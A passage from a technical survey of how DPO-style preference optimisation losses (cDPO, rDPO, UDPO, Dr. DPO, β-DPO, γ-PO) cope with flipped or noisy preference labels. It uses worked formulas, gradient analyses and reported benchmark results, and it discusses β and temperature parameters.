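Such a simple correction works because reversing a label changes its gradient's push towards response A by exactly 1, from σ(−z) to −σ(z), whatever the value of z. Random flips therefore reduce DPO's average push by ε everywhere, and adding a constant can restore it. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the same property to defend against an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse. These flips are not random, so rDPO's proof does not cover them. The defence discards the pairs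 whose reversal would change the gradient most, without trying to identify which labels the attacker reversed.

### Putting the flips into the model

The noisy likelihood treats σ(z) as the probability of the clean preference and calculates how likely the recorded label is after the flips:

loss = −log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

Luo and colleagues call this the exact likelihood for a known flip rate. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method, uses the same likelihood with one flip rate per annotator. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair, which raises the problem of estimating it.

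The noisy-likelihood loss resembles cDPO's, but it takes the logarithm of an average instead of averaging two logarithms. Because −log is convex, the cDPO loss is always at least as large, and Chowdhury and colleagues derive it as an upper bound on the noisy-likelihood loss. Minimising this bound gives a different answer from minimising the noisy-likelihood loss itself.

Chowdhury and colleagues reject both losses as biased because neither averages to the clean DPO loss. With the right ε, however, the noisy likelihood still has its minimum at the clean probability, and training depends on the location of the minimum rather than the value of the loss.

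### One pair under four losses

The figures in this example are calculated from the formulas, not measured in an experiment. Suppose 90 of 100 careful judgements favour A, so p = 0.9, and 20% of the labels then flip. Of the 90 labels for A, 18 become labels for B, and 2 of the 10 labels for B become labels for A. This leaves 74 labels for A, so q = 0.74.

| Loss (ε = 0.2) | Optimal preference probability | Optimal z |
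|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| cDPO | 0.644 | 0.59 |
| rDPO | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Noisy likelihood | 0.90 | 2.20 |

DPO fits the recorded preference rate of 0.74, which flipped labels have already reduced. cDPO reduces it again, to 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644. DPO therefore recovers a little under half of the true reward difference of 2.20, and cDPO recovers about a quarter.

For rDPO, the average target is 4/3 × 0.74 − 1/3 × 0.26 = 0.9. The noisy likelihood gives the same value, since 0.2 + 0.6σ(z) = 0.74 when σ(z) = 0.9.

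Both corrections depend on the right value of ε. For the same 74 labels, an assumed flip rate of 0.1 gives a corrected probability of 0.80, a rate of 0.25 gives 0.98, and a rate of 0.3 gives 1.1, which is not a valid probability. At 0.3, both losses keep falling as z grows, so the model moves towards certainty about a preference that one in ten careful judges does not share.

### A target above one

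In the one-line notation, ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^z) − z and ℓ(−z) = log(1 + e^z). Substituting these into the rDPO loss gives

log(1 + e^z) − t·z, with t = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

The target is 1.33 at ε = 0.2 and 3 at ε = 0.4. When many judges have labelled the same pair, the targets for the two kinds of label average to an ordinary probability, as in the example. With a single label, σ(z) can never reach the target of 1.33. The loss therefore keeps falling, roughly like −z/3 as z grows, and has no lower limit, whereas the DPO loss on a hard label levels off at zero.

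rDPO's gradient weight is σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which is DPO's weight plus a constant. The constant is 0.125 at ε = 0.1, 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4. The next table, also calculated from the formulas, compares the weights at ε = 0.2.

| Loss | Weight at z = −5 | Weight at z = 0 | Weight at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| cDPO | 0.793 | 0.300 | −0.193 |
| rDPO | 1.327 | 0.833 | 0.340 |
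| Noisy likelihood | 0.020 | 0.300 | 0.005 |

At z = 5, the gradient from a label is about 50 times as large under rDPO as under DPO. On a single pair whose margin can move freely, 100 units of training (the learning rate times the number of steps) raise z from 0 to 4.6 under DPO and to about 34 under rDPO. At β = 0.1, the rDPO value corresponds to a log-ratio margin of more than 340.

rDPO amplifies wrong labels as well as correct ones. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that it moves the model further in the wrong direction on a flipped pair than DPO or cDPO does. They rely on the correct labels to outweigh this effect. This works if similar pairs share parameters and their labels offset one another. If a large model memorises each label separately, as can happen after several passes through the data, rDPO pushes it harder towards the wrong labels.

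The noisy likelihood behaves differently because it lets the model doubt a label. Its push is w − σ(z), where

w = (1 − ε)σ(z) / [(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)]

is the probability, according to the current model, that the recorded label is right. The loss thus acts like a soft label that changes during training. At z = −5, w is only 0.026, so the pair hardly affects the model. The weight peaks at 1/3, when z is about −0.7, and fades on both sides, which makes this a redescending loss. The drawback is that a correct label loses its influence too if the model is confidently wrong.

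For any pair, the weight under the noisy likelihood equals rDPO's weight times a factor that depends only on the absolute value of z. At ε = 0.2, the factor is 0.36 at z = 0 and 0.015 at z = 5 or −5. The relative weight of correct and reversed labels on a pair is therefore the same under both losses. In the worked pair, with z = 1 for the correct label and z = −1 for the reversed one, the reversed label has 1.8 times the weight of the correct one, compared with 2.7 times under DPO and almost 8 times under cDPO. With plenty of labels on one pair, the two corrections give the same answer, but the noisy likelihood gives much less weight than rDPO to pairs about which the model is already confident.

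### What rDPO's guarantee covers

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the rDPO policy approaches the best policy as the data grows. The main result is for log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of d fixed features, less a normalising term. For a language model, this corresponds to training only the last layer. With n preference pairs, the error in the learned weights is, with high probability, of order

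(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n).

The order notation omits a factor that depends on β and on the slope of the logistic curve. Where preferences are nearly certain, the curve is almost flat and the bound is much weaker.

To turn this into a statement about reward, the proof assumes coverage, which means that the features of the dataset's responses, which come from the starting model, vary in every direction. A direction that never varies in the data could affect the reward without affecting the labels. With coverage, the trained policy's average reward falls short of the optimum by an amount of the same order, multiplied by √κ. Here κ measures how widely the features vary under the policies considered, relative to how much they vary under the starting model in the direction where they vary least. It may grow in proportion to d.

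rDPO's correction removes the bias caused by flipped labels, but it cannot restore the information lost to the flips. To reach a given accuracy, rDPO therefore needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, or about 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) also appears in Im and Li's result for standard DPO.

The cost also appears in the variance. Since ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z) is simply −z, the rDPO loss on a pair varies over random flips with a standard deviation of

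|z| · √(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε).

This is 0.67|z| at ε = 0.2 and 2.4|z| at ε = 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues report a variance that stays bounded for every ε, but they calculate it before dividing by 1 − 2ε. Leaving out the division doesn't move the minimum, but it shrinks the signal along with the noise, so the bound doesn't show how unreliable the estimate becomes near ε = 1/2.

The same thing is visible in the gradients. At the start of training with ε = 0.4, each label has a weight of 2.5. Out of 100 labels, the 60 correct ones contribute a total of 150 and the 40 wrong ones contribute 100 in the opposite direction, which leaves a net of 50. Under DPO, 100 clean labels also give a net of 50, but with no opposing contributions.

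The theorem may guarantee little about a real language model. For neural policies, the bound contains a term that does not shrink as n grows. Even without that term, the bound would still be weak, because d is the number of trained parameters, and fully fine-tuning a model with hundreds of millions of parameters on 10,000 pairs would make √(d/n) far greater than 1. The theorem also requires that preferences follow Bradley–Terry, that flips be random and that ε be known, but Chowdhury and colleagues choose ε by cross-validation.

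### rDPO in the original experiments

The first test used IMDb film reviews. GPT-2 Large received the first 20 tokens of a review and wrote four continuations, which gave six pairs per prompt. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, reversed 40% of the labels at random, and trained on 10,000 pairs for 1,000 steps. The table shows the average reward of the trained models' reviews.

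| Method | After 200 steps | After 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

rDPO matched DPO on clean labels throughout, as the theory predicts. The task suits it unusually well, though. The flips really were random, and the clean label always named the more positive review, so certainty was the right answer. With 40% flips, the optimum for DPO on such data is z = 0.41 and for cDPO only 0.08, while rDPO has no finite optimum and continues to sharpen the policy. A test that scores only the positivity of the text rewards this. It does not penalise a model for drifting away from the reference.

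With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the corrected loss raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.94. Label smoothing also helped, raising the average to 0.87, although it had reduced the reward in the DPO experiment.

The second test used HH-RLHF with no added flips. Chowdhury and colleagues tried flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4 for rDPO, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. They then measured win rates against the dataset's chosen responses and compared how much each method improved on the fine-tuned starting model's rate. Llama-2-13B-chat judged the first model in the table and GPT-4 the second.

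| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The gains over DPO are smaller than on IMDb, and the comparison with cDPO slightly favours rDPO because the researchers chose ε to suit it. The best value of ε, 0.1, is well below the 25% noise that papers usually attribute to this dataset. That would make sense if much of the supposed noise is honest disagreement, which rDPO should not correct for.

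### UDPO and the assumed flip rate

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, introduce a loss called unbiased DPO (UDPO):

−log[(e^z + a)/(e^z + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε).

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − ε gives (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z), so UDPO is the noisy likelihood apart from a constant that does not affect training. Chowdhury and colleagues had dismissed this loss as biased two years before the 2026 paper called it "unbiased", but the two papers use the word differently. For Chowdhury and colleagues, it means that the loss is an unbiased estimate of the clean loss, as rDPO is. In the 2026 paper, it means that the loss has its minimum at the clean preference, as UDPO does.

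UDPO mainly adds analysis, a way of setting a, and tests on newer models. The analysis includes a proof that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, minimising the loss gives the most accurate possible prediction of which response wins. The largest gradient weight shrinks as a approaches 1, and at a = 0.8 it is only 0.056. Wang and colleagues therefore also offer a rescaled version, α-UDPO, which in this case multiplies the loss by about 18 to bring the largest weight back to 1.

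#### Does UDPO need to know the flip rate?

Wang and colleagues consider a precise estimate of the flip rate unrealistic, so they treat a as a setting to tune. They also prove that the loss still leads to the right solution if the assumed flip rate is at least as high as the true one, a property they call downward compatibility. This makes it safe, in their view, to guess high, and they suggest that α-UDPO with a = 0.8, which corresponds to an assumed flip rate of 44%, will usually be enough.

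The proof assumes that the clean preference is always certain, p = 1. The correct z is then infinite, so guessing too high cannot overshoot it. If p is 0.9 and the true flip rate is 20%, as in the worked example, UDPO with a = 0.8 still drives the model to certainty instead of 0.9. It does the same for every pair on which more than about 56% of the recorded labels agree. With this setting, UDPO learns which response most judges prefer but not how large that majority is.

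rDPO is downward compatible under Wang and colleagues' assumption that preferences are certain, although they say it is not. Its average target is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is at least 1 whenever the assumed ε is too high, so its loss, like UDPO's, falls steadily as z grows. The practical difference is that UDPO's gradient fades at large margins and rDPO's does not.

#### Results for UDPO

The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and Reddit summaries, each with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels reversed, and UltraFeedback without added flips. Wang and colleagues trained every method for three passes through the data, and searched three values of ε for cDPO and rDPO and three values of a for UDPO. GPT-5 compared each trained model's responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model on 1,000 prompts. The table's first two columns average the win rates over both smaller datasets and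 all three flip rates.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, average | Qwen-3-1.7B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Qwen-3-8B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.4% | 65.9% | 65.4% | 56.3% |
| cDPO | 70.7% | 63.6% | 63.1% | 55.1% |
| IPO | 81.8% | 72.0% | 72.7% | 57.8% |
| rDPO | 84.7% | 74.5% | 72.1% | 58.3% |
| UDPO | 85.9% | 79.4% | 74.3% | 60.6% |

In all four columns, both corrections scored higher than DPO and cDPO scored lower, in line with the worked example. UDPO's advantage over rDPO was less consistent. With Llama-3.2-3B and 40% flips, the two scored within about a point of each other on both datasets. With Qwen-3-1.7B and 20% flips, UDPO led by 8 points on the dialogues and almost 11 on the summaries. α-UDPO scored within about a point of UDPO in most settings.

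Flipped labels probably don't account for all of UDPO's gain over DPO. On the Reddit summaries, UDPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's win rate from 72.2% to 86.3% even with no labels deliberately flipped. IPO, which doesn't correct for flips, reached 86.5% on the same data. The original labels are themselves noisy, but DPO may also have overfitted during three passes over the data. Liang and colleagues had seen DPO's win rate fall between the first and third pass on similar data with 20% of labels flipped.

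Other tests support the main results. Wang and colleagues made flips more likely on pairs with similar reward scores, which breaks the assumption of a single flip rate. At an average flip rate of 40%, Qwen-3-1.7B scored 56.4% with DPO, 63.7% with rDPO and 68.0% with UDPO on the dialogues. Three human judges also compared responses to 100 prompts from the same model trained with 40% random flips. The win rate was 62.6% for DPO and 67.6% for UDPO, a gap of 5 points, compared with 9 points when GPT-5 was the judge.

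The same loss can train a reward model. When a reward model trained this way picked the best of 20 responses from Llama-3.2-3B, the chosen responses won 79.4% of comparisons on average, against 75.5% with the ordinary loss and 75.7% with the rDPO correction. Both corrections have the same optimum when ε is right, so the difference between them probably comes from how they weight individual pairs or from the choice of settings.

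### When "rDPO" means cDPO

Some papers print the wrong formula for rDPO. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) write it with a plus sign, as (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z), which is the formula for cDPO. They then describe rDPO as a form of label smoothing and compare their own method with it on that basis.

Their "rDPO" baseline scored 47.8% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 46.8% for DPO. The printed formula suggests that this result is for cDPO, but the code may have used the correct rDPO loss. The two methods move the optimum in opposite directions, so the score is hard to use as evidence about either.

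The easiest way to tell cDPO from rDPO in code is to check the sign between the two terms of the loss. Training logs can also show which one is in use. At ε = 0.2, the cDPO loss cannot fall below 0.50, whereas the rDPO loss on a pair becomes negative once z passes about 1.

Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) make a different error in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*. They quote rDPO correctly, then extend it to a version of DPO that scores each segment of a response. Both terms in the extended formula contain the same loss L, when one should have the two responses swapped. The expression [(1 − ε)L − εL]/(1 − 2ε) therefore simplifies to L, which removes the correction. Their main method concerns small errors in the segment scores and does not depend on this formula, but code copied from the formula would apply no correction for flipped labels.

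## What do the temperature-like parameters control?

In preference optimisation, "temperature" can mean the β of the DPO loss, the randomness of a judge, a weighting parameter called β′, or the randomness of generated text. These quantities act at different stages.

| Quantity | Where it acts | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| β | The DPO loss | The model needs a smaller margin h to express the same preference |
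| Annotator temperature ω | The judge's choice | Labels come closer to coin flips |
| β′ | The average over pairs in a method called Dr. DPO | Pairs count more equally |
| Sampling temperature T | Text generation | The output becomes more random |

The notation adds to the confusion because β can act as a temperature or an inverse temperature. In physics, a temperature divides an energy and an inverse temperature multiplies it. β does both, since it divides the reward in the optimal policy, exp(r/β), and multiplies the margin in the loss, βh. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which gives each pair its own β, accordingly calls it a "temperature/inverse-temperature parameter". In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), β is the judge's noise, so a larger value means less reliable labels. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), β is the reward weights divided by the judge's temperature, so a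 larger value means more decisive choices.

### Noisy judges and the KL penalty

The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues assumes a judge with ω = 1. To see what happens with other judges, let λ be the strength of the KL penalty that a developer wants, and let Δ be the true reward difference. The best policy then has a margin of h = Δ/λ. The labels have log-odds of Δ/ω, and DPO fits βh to them, so with plenty of data

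h = Δ/(βω).

DPO therefore recovers the reward divided by ω, so it reaches the intended policy only if β = λ/ω. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) states this relation explicitly.

Suppose a judge with ω = 1 gets a pair right 90% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.2. At ω = 2, the log-odds halve to 1.1 and the judge is right 75% of the time. With β = 0.1, the margin falls from 22 to 11, so training multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by 59,000 instead of 3.5 billion. At the same β, noisier judges therefore leave the policy closer to the reference model.

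Halving β would restore the margin, but ω = 2 can't be inferred from the labels. A judge with ω = 2 and a reward difference of 4.4 makes the same choices as a judge with ω = 1 and a difference of 2.2, so collecting more labels does not help. *The Missing Coefficients* models the reward as a weighted sum of several features and forces the weights to sum to one, which fixes the reward's scale and so separates ω from the reward difference.

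If ω is the same for every pair, this matters little. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the best one unknowingly compensates for ω, although that β may not suit another dataset. But when judges find some prompts harder than others, two pairs with the same reward difference get different margins, and no single β can correct both.

### Why β cannot undo random flips

With random flips, DPO's optimum satisfies σ(βh) = q, where q is the recorded preference probability. Changing β rescales every margin h by the same factor without changing q, but the flips shrink the log-odds by a different factor for each pair, so no single β can correct every margin. The table assumes a flip rate of 20% and a developer who wants the margins that clean labels would give at β = 0.1.

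| Clean probability p | Recorded probability q | Factor by which log-odds shrink | β that would restore the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 0.059 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.1 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 3.4 | 0.029 |

A β of 0.029 corrects the clearest pair but makes the margin on the closest pair twice as large as it should be. Under temperature noise, the factor would be ω in every row, so a single β would correct every pair.

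Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 40% of film-review pairs. Lowering β did not restore the rewards the model reached with clean data. Gao and colleagues had found that raising β did not help either.

### What β does in a finite run

Since DPO's best margin for a pair with a single hard label is infinite at every β, the margins that a model ends up with depend on where training stops. β affects them in two ways. The gradient of the loss with respect to h has the size

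β · σ(−βh).

The first β scales the step. The second determines how soon the push fades as the margin grows.

Kruzhilov models the end of training by assuming that a pair stops moving once this gradient falls below some tolerance g. Solving for the margin gives

h = (1/β) · log(β/g − 1).

If β is below 2g, the gradient is too weak from the start and the model stays at the reference. The final margin peaks at β ≈ 4.6g and then declines. In a test on HelpSteer3 with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and plain gradient descent, the KL divergence per token, averaged over five runs, was 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. It barely rose at the smallest values of β.

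The peak occurs at a β far below those used in practice. Kruzhilov estimates g at about 0.0006, which puts the end of the dead zone near β = 0.0012, while typical values of β are 0.1 to 0.5. He also derives g from the same curve the formula is meant to explain, so the good fit supports the predicted shape of the curve but not its scale. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale gradients, hide much of the effect until β is very small. At ordinary settings, a smaller β still tends to produce larger margins.

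The DPO loss depends only on the product βh, so it can't show how far a model has moved. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold. He proposes the centred softplus, which keeps DPO's optimum but removes the factor β from the gradient, so a developer can set the step size separately from β.

With noisy labels, a small β has two opposing effects. It makes wrong labels less dominant at a given margin. A reversed label at a margin of −10 has e^(10β) times the weight of a correct label at a margin of 10, which is 1.1 at β = 0.01, 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 0.5. But a small β also lets margins grow much larger before the gradient fades, so the model can memorise more wrong labels in a long training run.

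### Is DPO robust to low-quality responses?

Wu and colleagues distinguish reversed labels from "pointwise noise", meaning responses that are poor in themselves, and claim that DPO is inherently robust to the latter. They rewrite the RLHF objective as a search for the highest reward within a KL radius η of the reference model. The matching β is

β = √(V/(2η)),

where V is the variance of the reward under the reference model. A larger radius goes with a smaller β. Their argument is that a reference model trained on poor text needs a wider search, so β should be smaller.

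The formula converts a radius into a β, but it doesn't determine how large the radius should be. The claim that a worse reference model needs a larger radius is a separate but plausible assumption. When a reference model strongly favours the rejected response, only a large margin can reverse its preference, and a small β allows a large margin.

The experiments support this narrower point. For film reviews, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the reference model on text from an untuned GPT-2 Large, then ran DPO on unchanged preference pairs. When all the fine-tuning data was low-quality, β = 0.01 did better than 0.1. On Anthropic's HH dialogues, the best β fell as the share of rejected responses in the fine-tuning data rose.

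The poor text entered only through supervised fine-tuning, so the experiments show that a smaller β helps DPO recover from a bad starting point when the preference pairs are unaffected. They don't test DPO on pairs that contain incoherent responses. The recovery was also incomplete. At β = 0.1, the model with the worse reference earned clearly lower rewards at small KL divergences and caught up with the other model only beyond a divergence of about 10.

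### Dr. DPO and the meaning of β′

For reversed labels, Wu and colleagues propose Dr. DPO, which changes how the loss averages over pairs. Imagine that we can give the pairs unequal weights. We want the weighted log-likelihood to be as high as possible, but pay β′ times the KL divergence between our weights and equal ones. This has the same form as the RLHF objective, with pairs in place of responses, so the solution is again an exponential tilting. The weight of a pair is proportional to

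exp(log σ(z)/β′) = σ(z)^(1/β′).

Substituting these weights back gives the loss

−β′ · log(mean of σ(z)^(1/β′)),

which takes one extra line of code. In practice the mean runs over a batch, so a pair's weight depends partly on which other pairs are in it.

When β′ is large, the exponent is close to zero, so the weights are nearly equal and the loss approaches DPO's. When β′ is small, the pairs whose labels are already most likely under the model get almost all the weight. For a batch of two pairs with log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58 at β′ = 1, and 2.00 and 0.00 at β′ = 0.1.

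A pair's full push combines this weight with DPO's σ(−z). The next table shows that push relative to the push of a pair at z = 0 in the same batch.

| Scaled margin z | DPO | β′ = 2 | β′ = 1 | β′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.91 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 1.46 | 1.07 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

Dr. DPO gives a pair the largest gradient weight where σ(z) = 1/(1 + β′), and the weight falls off on both sides, so Dr. DPO has the redescending property that DPO lacks. At the default of β′ = 1, a reversed label at z = −1 gets the same weight as a correct one at z = 1. The first update is the same as DPO's because every pair starts at z = 0. Later updates depend on the model having learned mostly correct preferences by then.

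β′ also changes the optimum. Suppose a share q of the labels on a pair favours A and the margin can move freely. Setting the opposing pushes equal gives, for β′ above 1,

z = log[q/(1 − q)] · β′/(β′ − 1).

At β′ = 2, Dr. DPO doubles the recorded log-odds, the exact correction for a judge with ω = 2. Like a change in β, this doubling cannot correct for random flips on every pair. At β′ = 1 or below, there is no stable balance. A model that starts at z = 0 then moves towards certainty about whichever response most judges chose, so the default recovers the majority preference but not its strength.

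Dr. DPO stands for "distributionally robustifying DPO", and its paper describes the weights as a worst case. Distributionally robust training normally prepares for the worst case by giving more weight to examples with high loss. Dr. DPO gives them less, which makes sense if high loss signals a wrong label. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses "distributionally robust" in the ordinary sense. Its method trains against a set of possible preference models, in case the people who use a system differ from those who labelled the data.

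This reversal also weakens a theorem in the Dr. DPO paper. According to the theorem, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss on an ideal, correctly ranked dataset. But the proof gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood, which is a lower bound on the loss because the loss is the negative log-likelihood. A low Dr. DPO loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model would do well on clean data.

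#### The Dr. DPO experiments

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B for one pass through the HH dialogues, with β = 0.1 and β′ = 1. They measured how often the model's ranking of held-out pairs matched the labels, and how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen one.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
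|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 61.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every noise level, roughly 2 points above rDPO's. Its accuracy still fell 7 points between clean and heavily flipped data, almost as much as DPO's, which fell 8. Its win rate is harder to interpret because it rose 5 points when 40% of the labels were flipped, and the paper doesn't explain why wrong labels would improve the responses. Its 13-point win-rate lead over DPO at that noise level is therefore probably less reliable than the accuracies.

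With 40% of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO's KL divergence from the reference model was 8.0, against 8.3 for DPO, so its better results did not come from moving further from that model. With Llama-2-13B, it won 63.7% of comparisons, against 60.5% for rDPO and 59.1% for DPO. When the researchers masked or replaced up to 15% of the tokens to make the dialogues ambiguous, Dr. DPO was 0.4 to 1.8 points more accurate than DPO.

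### Changing β from batch to batch

In *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the same team also proposed adjusting β during training. The motivating experiment compared the original HH pairs, whose two responses are similar in quality, with pairs in which a weaker model had written the rejected response. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the win rate of Pythia-1.4B from 42% to 33% on the similar pairs, but a higher β helped on the pairs with a large quality gap.

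β-DPO therefore raises β for batches in which the model already separates the responses well:

β = β₀ · [1 + α(M − M₀)].

Here M is the batch's average scaled margin, calculated with the base value β₀, M₀ is a running average of M over earlier batches, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Before calculating β, the method randomly samples 80% of the batch, favouring pairs whose margins are close to M₀. This tends to leave out pairs with extreme margins, including strongly negative ones, where the label may be wrong.

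On the HH dialogues, β-DPO raised the win rate of Pythia-2.8B from 51.5% to 57.1%. Adjusting β without the filter gave 55.2%, and the filter alone gave 53.4%. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 40.4% to 43.4%.

Setting β separately for each pair worked much worse. On a mixture with 40% large-gap pairs, DPO won 29% of comparisons, the batch rule 35% and the pair-level rule 17%. One possible reason is that, with α = 1, the formula gives a negative β to any pair whose margin is more than 1 below the average. A negative β would train the model towards the rejected response unless the code sets a minimum. Averaging over a batch makes negative values much less likely.

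Wu and colleagues did not add flipped labels in these experiments, so β-DPO's gains show that β should suit the gap between responses, but are only indirect evidence that the method tolerates wrong labels. The best evidence on noise is that dropping the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients worked better than dropping the 20% with the smallest, as one would expect if many of the large-gradient pairs were mislabelled.

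### Moving the target margin

γ-PO, a method from Sun and colleagues, leaves β unchanged and gives each pair its own offset γ, so the loss becomes −log σ(z − γ). This raises the target margin for pairs the model separates clearly and lowers it for ambiguous ones. The method sets the offsets by minimising the same loss plus a penalty that keeps them from becoming too unequal.

The effect on the gradients is easiest to see without the penalty. If two pairs at z = 1 and z = 2 have offsets that must average 1, equal offsets give them gradient weights of 0.50 and 0.27. The loss is lowest with offsets of 0.5 and 1.5, which give both pairs a weight of 0.38. The penalty limits how far the offsets move, so γ-PO makes the weights more even but not equal. As with other positive offsets, a pair still has close to the maximum weight when the model strongly favours the response labelled as worse.

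Sun and colleagues interpret the method as label smoothing that is stronger for ambiguous pairs, but their formula for the equivalent smoothing level has the opposite sign. When the model favours the recorded response, lowering the offset corresponds to a negative smoothing level, and raising it to a positive one. The formula also equates the values of the two losses, not their gradients. Raising an offset strengthens the push towards a label, whereas smoothing weakens it.

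The main results are for γ-PO combined with SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference model and uses a fixed target margin. With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.1% to 39.0%. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. A reward model chose the training pairs by picking the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, so the labels probably contained few of the errors that γ-PO is meant to handle.

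### A separate noise scale for each prompt

The most direct answer to judges whose temperature varies is to estimate it for each prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, divide by a learned scale s, which depends on the prompt, and also subtract a margin m based on how strongly the annotator preferred the response. They try both orders:

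−log σ(z/s − m) and −log σ((z − m)/s).

With m = 1 and s = 2, the first version requires z to exceed 2 before the model counts as having met the target, while the second requires 1 and merely makes the loss less steep. Leaving out the strength margin, a scale that matched the judge's ω would make z equal to the true reward difference on every prompt, which no single β can do. (Geometric averaging also shrinks z for uncertain pairs, but by a factor taken from soft labels.)

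Choices alone can't determine the scale s, for the same reason that they can't determine ω. Khorasani and colleagues prove that known strength margins can determine s, but only if no single set of scores for the responses fits them. Suppose A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit these margins, so s remains undetermined. If A beat C by only 1, no scores would fit, and the margins would determine s. The theorem also assumes that the model's scores for the comparisons are known, but in practice only labels are available. Most prompts in the training data have only one pair of responses, which is never enough to determine s.

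The practical method shares information across prompts instead. It splits the prompts into five groups and trains five pilot models, each on four of the groups. Each pilot scores the pairs it has not seen. A small network learns from these scores to predict s from a prompt's features, with s limited to between 0.5 and 2. The network stays frozen while the final model trains. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted scale may reflect the pilots' mistakes as well as the annotators' uncertainty. They also show that differences in response length alone can give two prompts different scales, so their preferred version divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response.

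That version, built on the second loss, won 68.0% of comparisons with DPO on 400 HelpSteer3 prompts and 65.3% on 800, counting ties as partial wins. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a reward model judged the comparisons. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the version's length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO. It differs from DPO in the strength margins, the prompt scales and the length normalisation, so it is unclear how much the noise scale contributed to these results.

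### Temperature at generation

Sampling temperature acts after training and does not change the learned margins. At each step of generation, it divides the log-odds between possible next tokens by T. For a one-token answer, the log-odds of A over B are the reference model's log-odds plus h, and T divides the whole sum. Lowering T therefore also magnifies the log-odds the model had before preference training, whereas lowering β enlarges only h.

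The choice of T can change the result of a comparison between objectives. On Reddit summaries, Wu and colleagues found that Dr. DPO's win rate exceeded DPO's by 17 points at T = 0 (62% to 45%), by 25 points at T = 0.5 and by only 6 points at T = 1 (28% to 21%). In the *β-DPO* experiments on the same task, DPO's win rate fell to 25% at T = 1, while β-DPO's was still 54%.

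## Which losses keep a wrong label from dominating?

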